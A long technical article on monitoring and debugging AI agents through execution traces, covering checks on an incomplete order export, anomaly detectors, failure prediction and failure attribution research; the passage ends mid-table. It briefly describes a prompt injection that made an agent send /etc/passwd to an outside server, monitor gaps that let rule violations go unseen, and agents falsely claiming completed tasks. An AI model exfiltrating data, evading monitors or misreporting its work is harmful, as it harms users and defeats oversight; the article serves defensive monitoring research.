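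According to OpenTelemetry, recording content directly on the spans best suits settings such as pre-production, where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any privacy rules that apply. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only references to it on the spans. Engineers can then examine timings and errors without access to customers' messages.

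Content recorded on spans can also take up much more space than the original data. Suppose each page of orders goes through the model's context and the harness sends the whole history with every model call. Each page then appears in the recorded input of every later call. By the call after the 70th page, these inputs contain 1 + 2 + … + 70 = 2,485 pages. At 20 kilobytes per page, that is about 50 megabytes for 1.4 megabytes of orders.

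The trace store would then hold a second copy of the shop's customer data. Wang recommends that companies decide in advance where they may capture full content, what they filter out, where the data may go, how long they keep it and who can retrieve it. For the export, developers could avoid most of the problem by recording the page requested, the number of orders returned and the marker for the next page instead of each call's content.

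The CNCF team then runs an automated analysis of the stored trace of every completed run, checking its duration, cost, number of tool calls and signs of a loop. People review only the runs that the analysis flags. The team also sends an alert when a run costs more than some multiple of the agent's recent average, and it advises others to set up cost alerts first. This alert can catch an agent stuck in a loop, but it would miss the faulty export, which costs unusually little because it makes one request instead of 70. To catch that export, the alert would also need to flag unusually low costs.

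When a reviewer confirms a failure, a developer can turn it into a regression test, which shows whether a later change brings the fault back. The trace provides the request and the format of the service's reply, but it contains only the first page because the agent never asked for another. The developer has to supply the rest, preferably with invented customers:

```
orders_service = mock with pages of 200, 200 and 57 orders,
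                 each page except the last pointing to the next

run_agent("Export all orders to orders.csv")

assert order_numbers("orders.csv") == order_numbers(orders_service)
```

Comparing the order numbers also catches duplicates, which a row count would miss. Because the agent's behaviour varies, the developer should run the test many times.

### Four checks on the export

The checks determine which runs reach a reviewer. The table shows the results of four possible checks on the original failure and some variations of it, assuming that the harness records content.

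| What happens | Next-page rule flags it? | Database count flags it? | Comparison with past runs flags it? | Model judge flags it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops after page one, having always finished before | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The agent has stopped after page one on every run | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| The service returns one page without a marker | No | Yes | Only if earlier exports were complete | Perhaps |
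| The agent requests page one 70 times | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| The agent fetches every page but saves only the last | No | Yes | Only if it compares row counts | Perhaps |

The first check is a rule about the order of calls:

```
for each get_orders result that contains a next_page marker:
    flag the run unless a later get_orders call requests that page
```

This rule works without a count of existing orders, and it works from the agent's first day in use. It would raise a false alarm if a user asked only for the 50 newest orders, since stopping after page one would then be correct. It also depends on the service sending a marker. Dip and colleagues found that some APIs cut their results short without any error. If such an API also leaves out the marker, the rule can't detect the missing results.

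The database count compares the number of rows in the file with the number of orders in the shop's database. It catches missing orders whatever the cause, but it accepts 70 copies of page one because they also add up to 14,000 rows. New orders may arrive during the export, so the check should count only orders placed before the run began. The check is possible only because the shop has an independent record of the right number. A summary of customer complaints can't be checked this way, because no database contains the correct summary.

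Comparing a run with past runs requires no rule about paging and no access to the database. If recent exports made 70 requests and today's made one, today's stands out. But an agent that has always failed in the same way looks normal. The comparison can also miss a failure in a growing shop, whose daily exports might contain 198, 199 and 200 orders, then 200 every day after that, with no sudden change to detect. The accuracy of statistical detectors also depends on how much successful runs vary.

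The fourth check gives the request and the trace to a model judge, a language model that assesses whether the agent did what the user asked. It might detect the unused marker or the suspiciously round number of rows without a rule for either. It can also work out that a request for 50 orders needs only one page. But a judge may miss a marker at the end of a long result or accept the agent's confident last message, and it may give a different verdict if run again on the same trace. It also costs more to run than the other checks because it reads the whole trace.

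The next-page rule and the database count together flag all five variations. Writing these checks requires knowing about paging, though, and anyone who knows about it could also write the test. The comparison with past runs and the judge are less reliable here, but they might flag a failure nobody has thought of yet.

### Checks that block and checks that report

If these checks run after the export is finished, they can only report a failure, and by then the customer may have sent the incomplete file to an accountant. The harness could instead apply the next-page rule before it marks the task as finished, and prompt the model to continue if a page is left. It could also withhold the file until its row count matches the database's.

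Such a check has to run in the harness or at another point the action must pass through. A trace store usually receives a span only after the operation has ended, so a check there would usually run too late.

The CNCF team uses blocking checks against loops. It caps the number of steps in a run, gives each tool a call budget and stops an agent from making the same call twice in a row. The team treats alerts as a backup because an agent in a tight loop can use up its budget within seconds, before any alert arrives.

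False alarms do more harm when a check blocks an action than when it only reports it. If a check wrongly flags 1% of an agent's 10,000 daily runs, reporting leaves reviewers with 100 traces to dismiss each day, while blocking leaves 100 customers without their export. Blocking therefore makes most sense for exact rules and for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and deletions. A less certain check, such as a model judge, can hold the action until a person approves it. The agent cannot continue while it waits, so the CNCF team monitors how long approvals take.

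### How tests and monitoring differ

| | Tests before release | Trace monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Requests the developers choose | Whatever users ask for |
| Environment | Mocks, recordings or a copy of the real services | The real services and current data |
| Timing | Before release and after each change | During a run or after it |
| Known correct answer | Usually, because developers prepare the data | Sometimes, as with the order count, but often not |
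| Cost | Grows with the number of test runs | Grows with use, through storage, checks and review |
| Ability to prevent harm | Can stop a faulty version before any user is affected | Can stop an action if the check blocks; otherwise can only limit how often the harm recurs |

The main argument for monitoring is that inputs and environment differ between testing and use. When the shop takes its 201st order, the trace of the next export contains a next-page marker for the first time, even though no developer foresaw it.

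A developer who puts 457 invented orders into a mock knows what the file should contain, so a test can check the agent's output against the correct answer. In use, people often give a task to an agent because they don't have the answer. A monitor then has to rely on indirect signs, such as an unused marker, or on a second source of the same information.

Developers can also run exactly the same test before and after a change. With monitoring, they can't easily tell whether the agent got worse or its tasks got harder, as the dispute over Claude Code's session logs showed. But the most useful new tests may come from failures that monitoring finds.

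### How long a random sample takes to find a failure

Automated checks miss some failures, so companies may also have people review a random sample of runs. Suppose again that an agent makes 10,000 runs a day and fails once in 1,000. If reviewers read 1% of the runs, they read 100 a day and see an average of 0.1 failures. Even if they recognise every failure they see, they take ten days on average to find the first one.

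By then, the agent has failed about 100 times. The wait can be much longer than average. The chance of seeing no failure in d days is about e^(−0.1d), which is still 5% after 30 days. If reviewers recognise only half of the failures, the average wait doubles to 20 days.

Reading more runs by hand soon becomes expensive. If a reviewer needs five minutes per trace, 100 traces take more than eight hours, a full day's work. To read all 10,000 each day, the company would need more than 100 reviewers. A model judge could read them all for $500 a day at five cents per trace, but people would still need to deal with its errors.

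Reviewers find more failures when an automated check picks out suspicious runs for them. Suppose the check flags 100 runs a day and five of them are real failures. A reviewer who reads all 100 sees five failures a day, 50 times as many as in a random sample of the same size. But this reviewer never sees the failures that the check misses, so some of the reviewed runs should still be chosen at random. If 20 of the 100 are random, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs and escapes the check takes 50 days on average to appear among them.

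Some systems also keep only a sample of traces to reduce storage. OpenTelemetry lists attributes, such as the operation and the model, that should be available when a span begins to help decide whether to keep it. A decision made this early can't take into account whether the run later fails, so the system discards the same share of failures as of successes. If the system waits until the run has ended, it can keep every flagged trace, but it has to hold all the data until then.

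### Missing spans and outdated names

The conventions only describe how to record an operation. As Wang points out, agent spans appear only if the framework or added software produces them. Automatic recording may miss some tool calls, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add the missing spans by hand.

In a trace, a call without a span looks the same as a call the agent never made. If the harness failed to record the request for page two, the next-page rule would flag a complete export as incomplete. Missing spans can also hide real violations, which is more dangerous. If a rule forbids the agent to delete files and the deletion tool produces no spans, the agent can break the rule repeatedly without the monitor reporting it. Developers can look for such gaps by comparing the trace with an independent record, such as the order service's log of requests.

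Changes to the conventions can also silently disable a check. In a May 2026 talk, Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog, described teams that believe they send data in the version 1.37 format but actually send older or non-standard data. OpenTelemetry tells existing instrumentation to keep its old format by default, so a company can have both old and new formats in use. If a check selects runs by `gen_ai.provider.name` and one harness still writes `gen_ai.system`, the check skips that harness's runs and misses any problems in them.

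This problem resembles the 67 governance checks that ran no code, and a developer can address it the same way, by deliberately running an agent that stops after page one and seeing whether the alert arrives.

### Linking model messages to operating-system events

A harness that records every tool call may still record little about what each call did. If an agent runs a script in a shell, the trace may contain only one `execute_tool` span, even though the script reads files, starts other programs and contacts servers. An operating-system log would contain those events but not the instruction that led to them.

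*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines the two kinds of record. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. One program reads the messages between the agent and the model while the encryption library has them in plain text. Another records when the agent's processes start programs, open files or make network connections. Neither requires changing the agent or its harness.

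AgentSight then links the model's messages to the system events in three ways. It follows each process back to the one that started it, so it can attribute a script's actions to the agent. It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply. It also searches the event details for names from the reply, such as a file, a command or a web address. For example, if a reply contains the command `python build.py` and a shell started by the agent runs that command 200 milliseconds later, all three methods link the command to the reply.

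These signals do not definitively establish which message caused which action, although the paper claims they do. Two agents working in the same folder could mention the same file at nearly the same time. A script may also wait ten minutes before acting, leaving only the chain of processes to connect it to the agent.

A second language model checks the linked record for suspicious behaviour. In one test, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists a computer's user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model rated an attack highly likely because the agent's actions did not fit its task.

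In another test, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments. AgentSight detected this, but a simple rule against identical consecutive calls would have too. The evaluation has three such case studies, so it doesn't measure how often AgentSight misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

AgentSight seems to slow an agent only slightly. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without, and measured slowdowns of 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%. With so few runs, ordinary variation in the model's response time could account for part of these differences.

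AgentSight may pose a greater privacy risk because it reads the full text of the model's messages, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. The second model runs separately from the agent, so its analysis can come too late to stop an action. In the test with the hidden prompt, it analyzed the whole attack, including the transfer of the file to the outside server.

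## Detecting abnormal runs from the shape of their traces

Of the four checks on the order export, only the comparison with past runs can be learned from data. A program reduces each trace to a few numbers, such as the count of steps and the time taken, and learns from earlier runs which combinations are abnormal. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a study led by IBM Research, reports up to 98% accuracy for this approach. That figure depends heavily on how the study defined an abnormal run and how many of its runs were abnormal.

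### Two assistants and 16 features

The researchers recorded OpenTelemetry traces from two systems in which one agent delegates work to others: a stock-market assistant with three agents and nine tools, and a research and writing assistant with nine agents and six tools. To vary the runs, they combined different user requests, language models and system prompts, some of them deliberately vague.

They extracted 16 features from each trace, covering tokens, time, prompts, the model and the path, meaning the number and variety of steps. A run counted as abnormal if it had at least one of these faults:

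- **Drift:** the run took a different path from the one an expert expected for that request.
- **Cycle:** the run called any agent or tool more than once.
- **Error:** a span in the trace had an error status.

By these rules, 2,921 of the stock runs were abnormal and 1,804 were normal. These add up to 4,725, although the paper gives the total as 4,275. The sum is almost certainly right, because it equals 525 requests times three system prompts times three models and fits the reported test results. Of the 894 research runs, 573 were abnormal.

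### How XGBoost and SVDD learn

XGBoost learns from runs that people have labelled normal or abnormal. It builds a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "more than eight steps?" that ends in a score. It then adds more trees, often hundreds, each built to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. It classifies a new run as abnormal if the run's scores from all the trees total more than a set threshold.

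SVDD (support vector data description) learns from normal runs only, so developers don't need to collect failures to train it, but someone still has to confirm that the training runs were normal. It treats each run's features as the coordinates of a point and finds the smallest sphere that holds most of the points. If the sphere has centre a and radius R, SVDD flags a new run x when ‖x − a‖ > R. It can also transform the coordinates first, which allows an irregular boundary.

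The researchers kept 15% of the runs for testing. In the table, recall is the share of abnormal runs that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged runs that were abnormal. K-means, included for comparison, groups similar runs without labels and flags those in small or sparse groups.

| Assistant | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | XGBoost | 98.03% | 99.77% | 97.03% |
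| Stock market | SVDD | 96.47% | 97.91% | 96.35% |
| Stock market | K-means | 85.33% | 83.27% | 95.43% |
| Research and writing | XGBoost | 94.81% | 93.41% | 98.84% |
| Research and writing | SVDD | 89.63% | 87.50% | 97.67% |
| Research and writing | K-means | 82.96% | 90.91% | 81.40% |

### Labels that overlap with the features

About half of the abnormal stock runs contained a cycle. A program can find any repeated call by comparing the total number of steps with the number of distinct steps, and both counts were among the detectors' most influential features. The detectors were therefore partly relearning the rule that produced the labels. Explicit errors appeared in 43% of the abnormal runs, including some that also contained a cycle. An ordinary alert would catch these errors, so those runs are not silent failures in the sense used here.

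These labels would also be wrong for both the faulty and the correct order export. The faulty export calls each tool once and raises no error, so it would be labeled normal as long as the expert expected those two tools. A correct export calls the same tool 70 times, so it would be labeled abnormal, as a cycle.

XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 abnormal runs in the stock test set, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Many of the missed runs had taken a short, wrong path without a cycle or an error, and their features looked like those of normal runs. Pathak and colleagues call these strong examples of silent failures. A recall of 97% across all abnormal runs is weak evidence of how often the detectors catch such failures.

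The test may also have been easy because it repeated requests from training. Each stock request appears in nine runs, so if the researchers divided the runs at random, nearly every request in the test set also occurred in training. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither dataset has been released, so outsiders can't check for this overlap.

### When only 1% of runs are abnormal

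In the stock test set, 62% of the runs were abnormal. A working agent should fail much less often, and that changes how far anyone can trust an alert. The published figures imply that XGBoost found 425 of the 438 abnormal runs and raised one false alarm in about 271 normal runs. SVDD found 422 and raised nine false alarms. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, applies those rates to 10,000 runs of which 100 are abnormal:

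| | XGBoost | SVDD |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal runs flagged | 97 | 96 |
| Normal runs flagged | 37 | 329 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 73% | 23% |

The two detectors have almost the same recall, but SVDD's alerts are much less reliable because its higher false-alarm rate applies to 9,900 normal runs. Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because a program that never raises an alert would be correct on 99% of these runs.

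The 73% is very uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm. The 95% confidence interval for a false-alarm rate of one in 271 is about 0.01% to 2%, so the share of true alerts could be from 32% to 99%. For the research assistant, the same calculation gives a share of true alerts of only about 8% for XGBoost and 4% for SVDD.

Even SVDD's 23% could be useful for choosing which traces people read, but it would be a poor basis for stopping runs automatically.

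### Failures that leave a normal shape

Run length is a less reliable sign of failure when runs are labeled by their results. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 660 runs of agents that served simulated airline and shop customers, and judged success by the final state of the database. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

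Transcript length alone scored 0.74 for the airline, where failed runs tended to be longer, but 0.46 for the shop, where they were slightly shorter. A company that learned from airline runs to flag long transcripts as likely failures would do slightly worse than chance in the shop.

Most failures in this collection were omissions, in which the agent stopped early and handed the task back. An omission doesn't require a loop or an unusual tool, so its trace can look ordinary. The best single detector compared the model's internal activations with those from successful runs. It scored 0.79 overall, but only 0.62 on failures without any tool error. Companies that use a closed model through an API usually can't read its activations.

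A judge based on a Mistral model did no better and labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Judges can also miss failures. Advani found that they take an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it finished the task.

Changing the model can also change which failures occur. Ma and colleagues ran the same tasks with five models and found a different pattern of errors for each. The 25 detection methods they tested relied heavily on labelled failures and performed differently from model to model, so a team that switches models may have to collect and label traces again.

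### PrefixGuard's warnings during a run

All of these detectors work on finished traces. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the risk of failure after each step, while there is still time to act. It turns each step into a record of the action, the tool, its arguments and the result, and a small neural network processes the records in order, updating the estimate as it goes. The network learns from past runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the step where a failed run went wrong.

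PrefixGuard raises an alert when the estimate crosses a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using a separate set of successful runs, aiming to flag at most 10% of them. The table shows the results for predicting failure at any later point in the run. Lead is the average share of a failed run that remains at the first alert, counting missed failures as zero.

| Benchmark | Failed runs flagged before the last step | Lead | Successful runs flagged |
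|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 65.7% | 40.1% | 9.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 87.8% | 55.3% | 10.8% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 69.6% | 56.0% | 10.1% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 87.9% | 62.3% | 10.9% |

A separate version, trained to predict failure within three steps, flagged 99.7% of the failed customer-service runs, but its lead was only 16.5% of the run, or about three steps in a run of 20. Earlier methods gave even less warning. One based on unusual tool counts flagged every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with leads of 4% to 8%.

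False alarms are the main obstacle to using these warnings. If 1% of runs failed, a detector with the customer-service accuracy shown in the table would raise about 1,160 alerts in 10,000 runs, and only about 88 of them (8%) would correspond to actual failures. Every task in the test set also occurred in training, and Huang and colleagues state that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks and agents.

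A separate analysis checked retail runs against five explicit rules, such as the rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. Of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 21 broke at least one rule. In five of those 21, the shop's software never rejected the forbidden action. A monitor trained on final outcomes learns to classify such runs as good.

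### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor that recognises a hard task can warn at the first step without detecting anything wrong in the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can inflate a score. In its example, an agent attempts each of two programming tasks ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no data from the runs gives every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9.

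The ten failures and ten successes across both tasks form 100 failure-success pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly because the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one. It ranks one pair incorrectly, and the other 18 are ties, which count half. Its AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, even though it does no better than chance within either task.

The researchers then compared failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model. On about 80,000 runs of a coding agent with Llama 3 models, their predictor scored 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after 20. On runs with a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score stayed at about 0.50 throughout the first 20 turns. In another collection, covering 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict for more capable models. If that pattern holds, these monitors will become less useful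 as agents improve.

This comparison did not include PrefixGuard, so it is unclear how much of the system's performance would hold up. This matters because PrefixGuard's test set includes familiar tasks.

Signals inside the model might appear earlier. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports scores of 0.86 and 0.81 for predictions made from the internal states of two small models after one round of a crafting game. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried a similar method on two other models and compared runs of the same task, the average score was about 0.51. They suggest that early predictions from internal states can reflect task difficulty. The models and tasks also differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

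### Moving a monitor to another model

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trains a monitor only on healthy runs. At each step, the monitor predicts measurements of the next step, such as its wording, tool use and errors. It adds the prediction error to a running total and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. Several small deviations can therefore set off an alarm even if none would do so alone. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

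In simulated data, the average lead was 4.6 steps. With real agents and planted faults, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the collection, but at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. On a public collection of traces from other projects, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of their onset, which left little time for surprise to build up. The monitor detected only 4.8% of them with the limit set for 5% false alarms.

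The monitor also transferred badly. After training on runs of a Qwen model, it flagged 75% of the healthy runs of a Llama model given the same kinds of tasks and tools, and its AUROC was 0.53. When Dubey retrained it on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.89. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues independently tested the released monitor on coding runs and measured an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.55 through the first 30 steps. A team that changes its model will therefore probably need to retrain the monitor on new healthy runs before it can trust the alarms.

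Simple exact checks worked better on some of the same runs. They recompute any total the agent states from the results its tools returned, and confirm that the agent made every call the task required. They caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 correct runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting those failures, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. In that set, the checks caught 93% of failures with no false alarms in 64 correct runs, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 4.6%. The checks also require someone to know which calls a task needs.

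### When acting on a warning helps

A warning could save a lot of computation. In failed runs that triggered a warning, *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) found that about 47% to 64% of the tokens came after it. But an intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives the change in the success rate as

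p · r − (1 − p) · d

where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successful runs that it breaks. The change is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). Suppose an intervention rescues 40% of failing runs and breaks 2% of successful ones. It helps only if more than about 4.8% of runs would otherwise fail. For an agent that fails 1% of the time, it would lower the success rate by about 1.6 percentage points. In the paper's experiments, even perfect prediction of failures would have raised success by at most four to eight points, because correcting an agent midway is itself difficult.

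Stopping weak runs to use their tokens elsewhere also requires an accurate monitor. In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues that replayed recorded coding runs, stopping runs after five turns increased the number of tasks solved only when the monitor could separate runs of the same task with an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. Choosing which tasks to attempt based on their difficulty helped much more.

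Dubey got better results by repairing runs that the exact checks had flagged. The harness returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts, told it which check had failed, and let it continue. This corrected 45% of the wrong runs, compared with 16% when the agent tried again from the same point. Over 120 runs, success rose from 52% to 73%. The checks flagged no correct runs, so the repairs broke none. Retrying did not help when the tool was faulty, because the agent received the same bad result.

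## Finding the step that went wrong

Dubey's repair returned an agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts. That helps only if the mistake came after that step, and mistakes often come well before the first sign of trouble. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents asked to find the region with the highest infant-formula sales in a company's figures for early 2024. The web-browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, and the coding agent's program raised an error at step 6. Evidence that the date was wrong appeared only at step 11, and the team's final answer, "North", was incorrect. When the researchers had the small model Qwen3-8B diagnose the run, it identified step 6 as the source of the failure.

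An agent builds each step on what earlier steps left in its context. A file with the wrong date opens without an error, so the steps that use it can look normal. Any visible trouble appears later, as failed calls, contradictions and retries. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". In one example, a browsing agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends later steps trying to recover. A program that scores each step separately tends to identify one of those later steps as the mistake, because they look worse than the click.

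Failure attribution is the task of finding the step, and the agent if there are several, that caused a failed run.

### Correcting one step and replaying the rest

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for the total of September's orders, and the agent reports August's total. To find the cause, a developer can correct one step, let the agent continue from there, and see whether the result is right.

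| Step | What the agent did | Result after correcting only this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chose the order service from its list of tools | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Requested August's orders | Success: it adds up September's orders |
| 3 | Added up the amounts without noticing the dates | Success: it notices the dates and requests September |
| 4 | Tried to save the total in a missing folder, got an error and created the folder | Failure: it saves August's total at the first attempt |
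| 5 | Reported the total as September's | Success: it checks the dates before answering and starts again |

Step 2 is the earliest step whose correction turns the failure into a success, though correcting step 3 or 5 also does so. Only step 4 produced an error message, but correcting that step does not change the outcome.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this idea into a definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run after someone corrects the mistake at step t. The decisive error is at step

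t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Choosing the earliest step is a convention, and that step isn't always the best place for a fix. In the example, the developer might do better to have the harness check the order dates against the request at step 3, since that would catch a wrong month whatever its cause.

The definition also depends on what "the rest" means. Zhang, Yin and colleagues correct the later actions too, while AgenTracer lets the agents continue on their own after the correction. Suppose the agent had also used the wrong currency at step 3. Correcting step 2 would be enough under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition, because step 3 would then be corrected as well. Under AgenTracer's, the agent might repeat the currency mistake, and then no single correction would make the run succeed.

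Replay is harder in practice than in theory because the model's behaviour varies. Suppose the decisive error is at step 6, but the agent succeeds by luck on 20% of replays whichever harmless step the developer rewrites. If the developer replays once from each of the five earlier steps, the chance that at least one replay succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the developer would then blame a harmless step. Repeated replays with and without each correction would show whether the correction made the difference, but doing 20 of each at every step of a 20-step run would take 800 partial runs.

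The order service may also hold different data by now, and developers don't want to send a real payment again just to test the agent. Recorded tool results don't cover new requests from the corrected agent, such as the one for September's orders, so for those the developer needs a copy of the service in its earlier state.

### Three ways to ask a model

Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, most of them generated automatically, and published them as the Who&When dataset. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

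The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same steps using three methods. The table averages the results across the generated and hand-built systems, and across tests where GPT-4o did and didn't have the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
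| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the decisive step was barely better than guessing. When the model read the whole trace at once, it had enough context to identify the responsible agent but struggled to locate one step in a long text. On the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

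Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. Each label has to name one agent and one mistaken step, which is a poor fit for the content-filter crashes mentioned earlier. Those crashes make up nearly half of the hand-built systems' failures.

### How AgenTracer made its own labels

Labelling a failure takes a person 27 minutes, so people can't label enough examples to train a specialised model. AgenTracer labels runs automatically, starting from the traces of six multi-agent systems working on coding, mathematics and general research tasks.

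For a failed run, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, receives the trace, any error messages and the correct answer. It proposes a small correction to one step without giving away the solution, and the program replays the rest. The program tries the steps in order and stops at the first correction that leads to success. For a successful run, the method is fault injection. DeepSeek-R1 chooses a step to spoil, for instance by making a function return nothing, and if the replayed run fails, that step becomes the label. The two methods produced 2,476 labelled failures.

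Luck can affect both kinds of label. The published algorithm replays each correction once, so a lucky success, or a correction that reveals too much of the answer, moves the label earlier in the run. With fault injection, a run may fail on replay for a reason unrelated to the planted fault.

The researchers used these labels to train Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. For each trace, the model writes several answers, each naming an agent and a step, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. An answer in the required format scores

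½ · (1 if the agent is right, otherwise 0) + ½ · exp(−(t̂ − t*)² / 2)

where t̂ is the step it names and t* the labelled one. An answer with the right agent scores 1 if the step is exact, 0.80 if it is one step off and 0.57 if it is two steps off. The partial credit lets the model learn from near misses, which matters when it seldom hits the exact step.

The table compares the trained model with general models on Who&When, without access to the correct answers:

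| Model | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 19.0% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.4% | 6.9% | 65.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 6.9% | 57.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 3.4% | 59.5% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 39.5% | 3.5% | 60.3% | 5.6% |

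With the correct answers, AgenTracer-8B found 42.9% of the steps in the generated systems and the same 20.7% in the hand-built ones.

Training clearly helped: the same small model went from 3.5% to 20.7% on the hand-built systems. The claim that it beats much larger models is weaker. There were only 58 hand-built runs, and it found the faulty step in 12 of them, compared with 11 for Claude Sonnet 4. On the generated systems it did slightly worse than Sonnet. All the models read the whole trace at once, which was the worst of the three methods for finding steps in the earlier study.

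Three multi-agent systems used AgenTracer-8B's explanations to make another attempt, which raised their success by 4.8% to 14.2% over three rounds of feedback. Feedback from GPT-4.1 through an older method called CRITIC sometimes made results worse.

### The best results of 2026

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) seems to have the best published result on Who&When as of early October 2026. Its method, with the model GLM-5.2, found the right agent in 72.3% of the 184 failures and the exact step in 52.7%.

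DeFA first links each step to the later steps that used its output. It then marks steps that may violate the task's requirements and follows their effects along the links. Finally, a model predicts which step, if corrected, would have saved the run. In one example, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. Step 12 retrieved one ranking correctly, step 16 left out the tenth-place film when comparing the two, and step 19 reported five shared films instead of six. DeFA chose step 16, which matched the human label.

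The method accounts for most of the improvement. When GLM-5.2 read the whole trace at once, it found the exact step that went wrong in 17.9% of cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found that larger models did not consistently do better under direct prompting.

If a developer only needs the approximate step, the difference nearly disappears. The simple reading came within three steps of the right one in 68.5% of cases, and DeFA in 71.7%. But 126 of the 184 runs have at most ten steps, and in a ten-step run, a guess of step 5 is within three steps of seven of the ten. The longer hand-built runs are a better test. On those, *FALAT* (2026), another method that follows dependencies between steps, found the exact step in up to 29.1% of cases and came within five steps in up to 53.4%.

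Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues deal with downstream contamination using less computation, by drawing on the internal states of a small open model. Their method scores how abnormal each step looks, then passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on most. Every failed recovery that depended on the wrong click at step 12 therefore raises that click's score. The method found the faulty step in 47.6% of runs from the generated systems and 34.5% of runs from the hand-built ones, but the second figure is only about ten of 29 test runs. On the two parts of TraceElephant, another collection of failures, it found 35.7% and 23.2% of the faulty steps.

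Scores are much higher when researchers plant the mistakes. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, and even the simple reading found it in 69.7%. *ReCast* (2026) reports that each of the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro was made by injecting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. These runs were sound before the injection, whereas an agent that fails on its own may have made several mistakes, and experts may disagree about which one was decisive. The 52.7% score is therefore the better guide to failures in use, though some of the answers it counts as wrong may reflect faulty labels.

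### MAST's 14 kinds of failure

A developer with hundreds of failed runs may first want to know what kinds of failure they contain. The best-known scheme for this is MAST, from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Six experts read about 150 traces without a prepared list of categories and wrote down the failures they saw. They arrived at 14 kinds in three groups:

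| Group | Share of labelled failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
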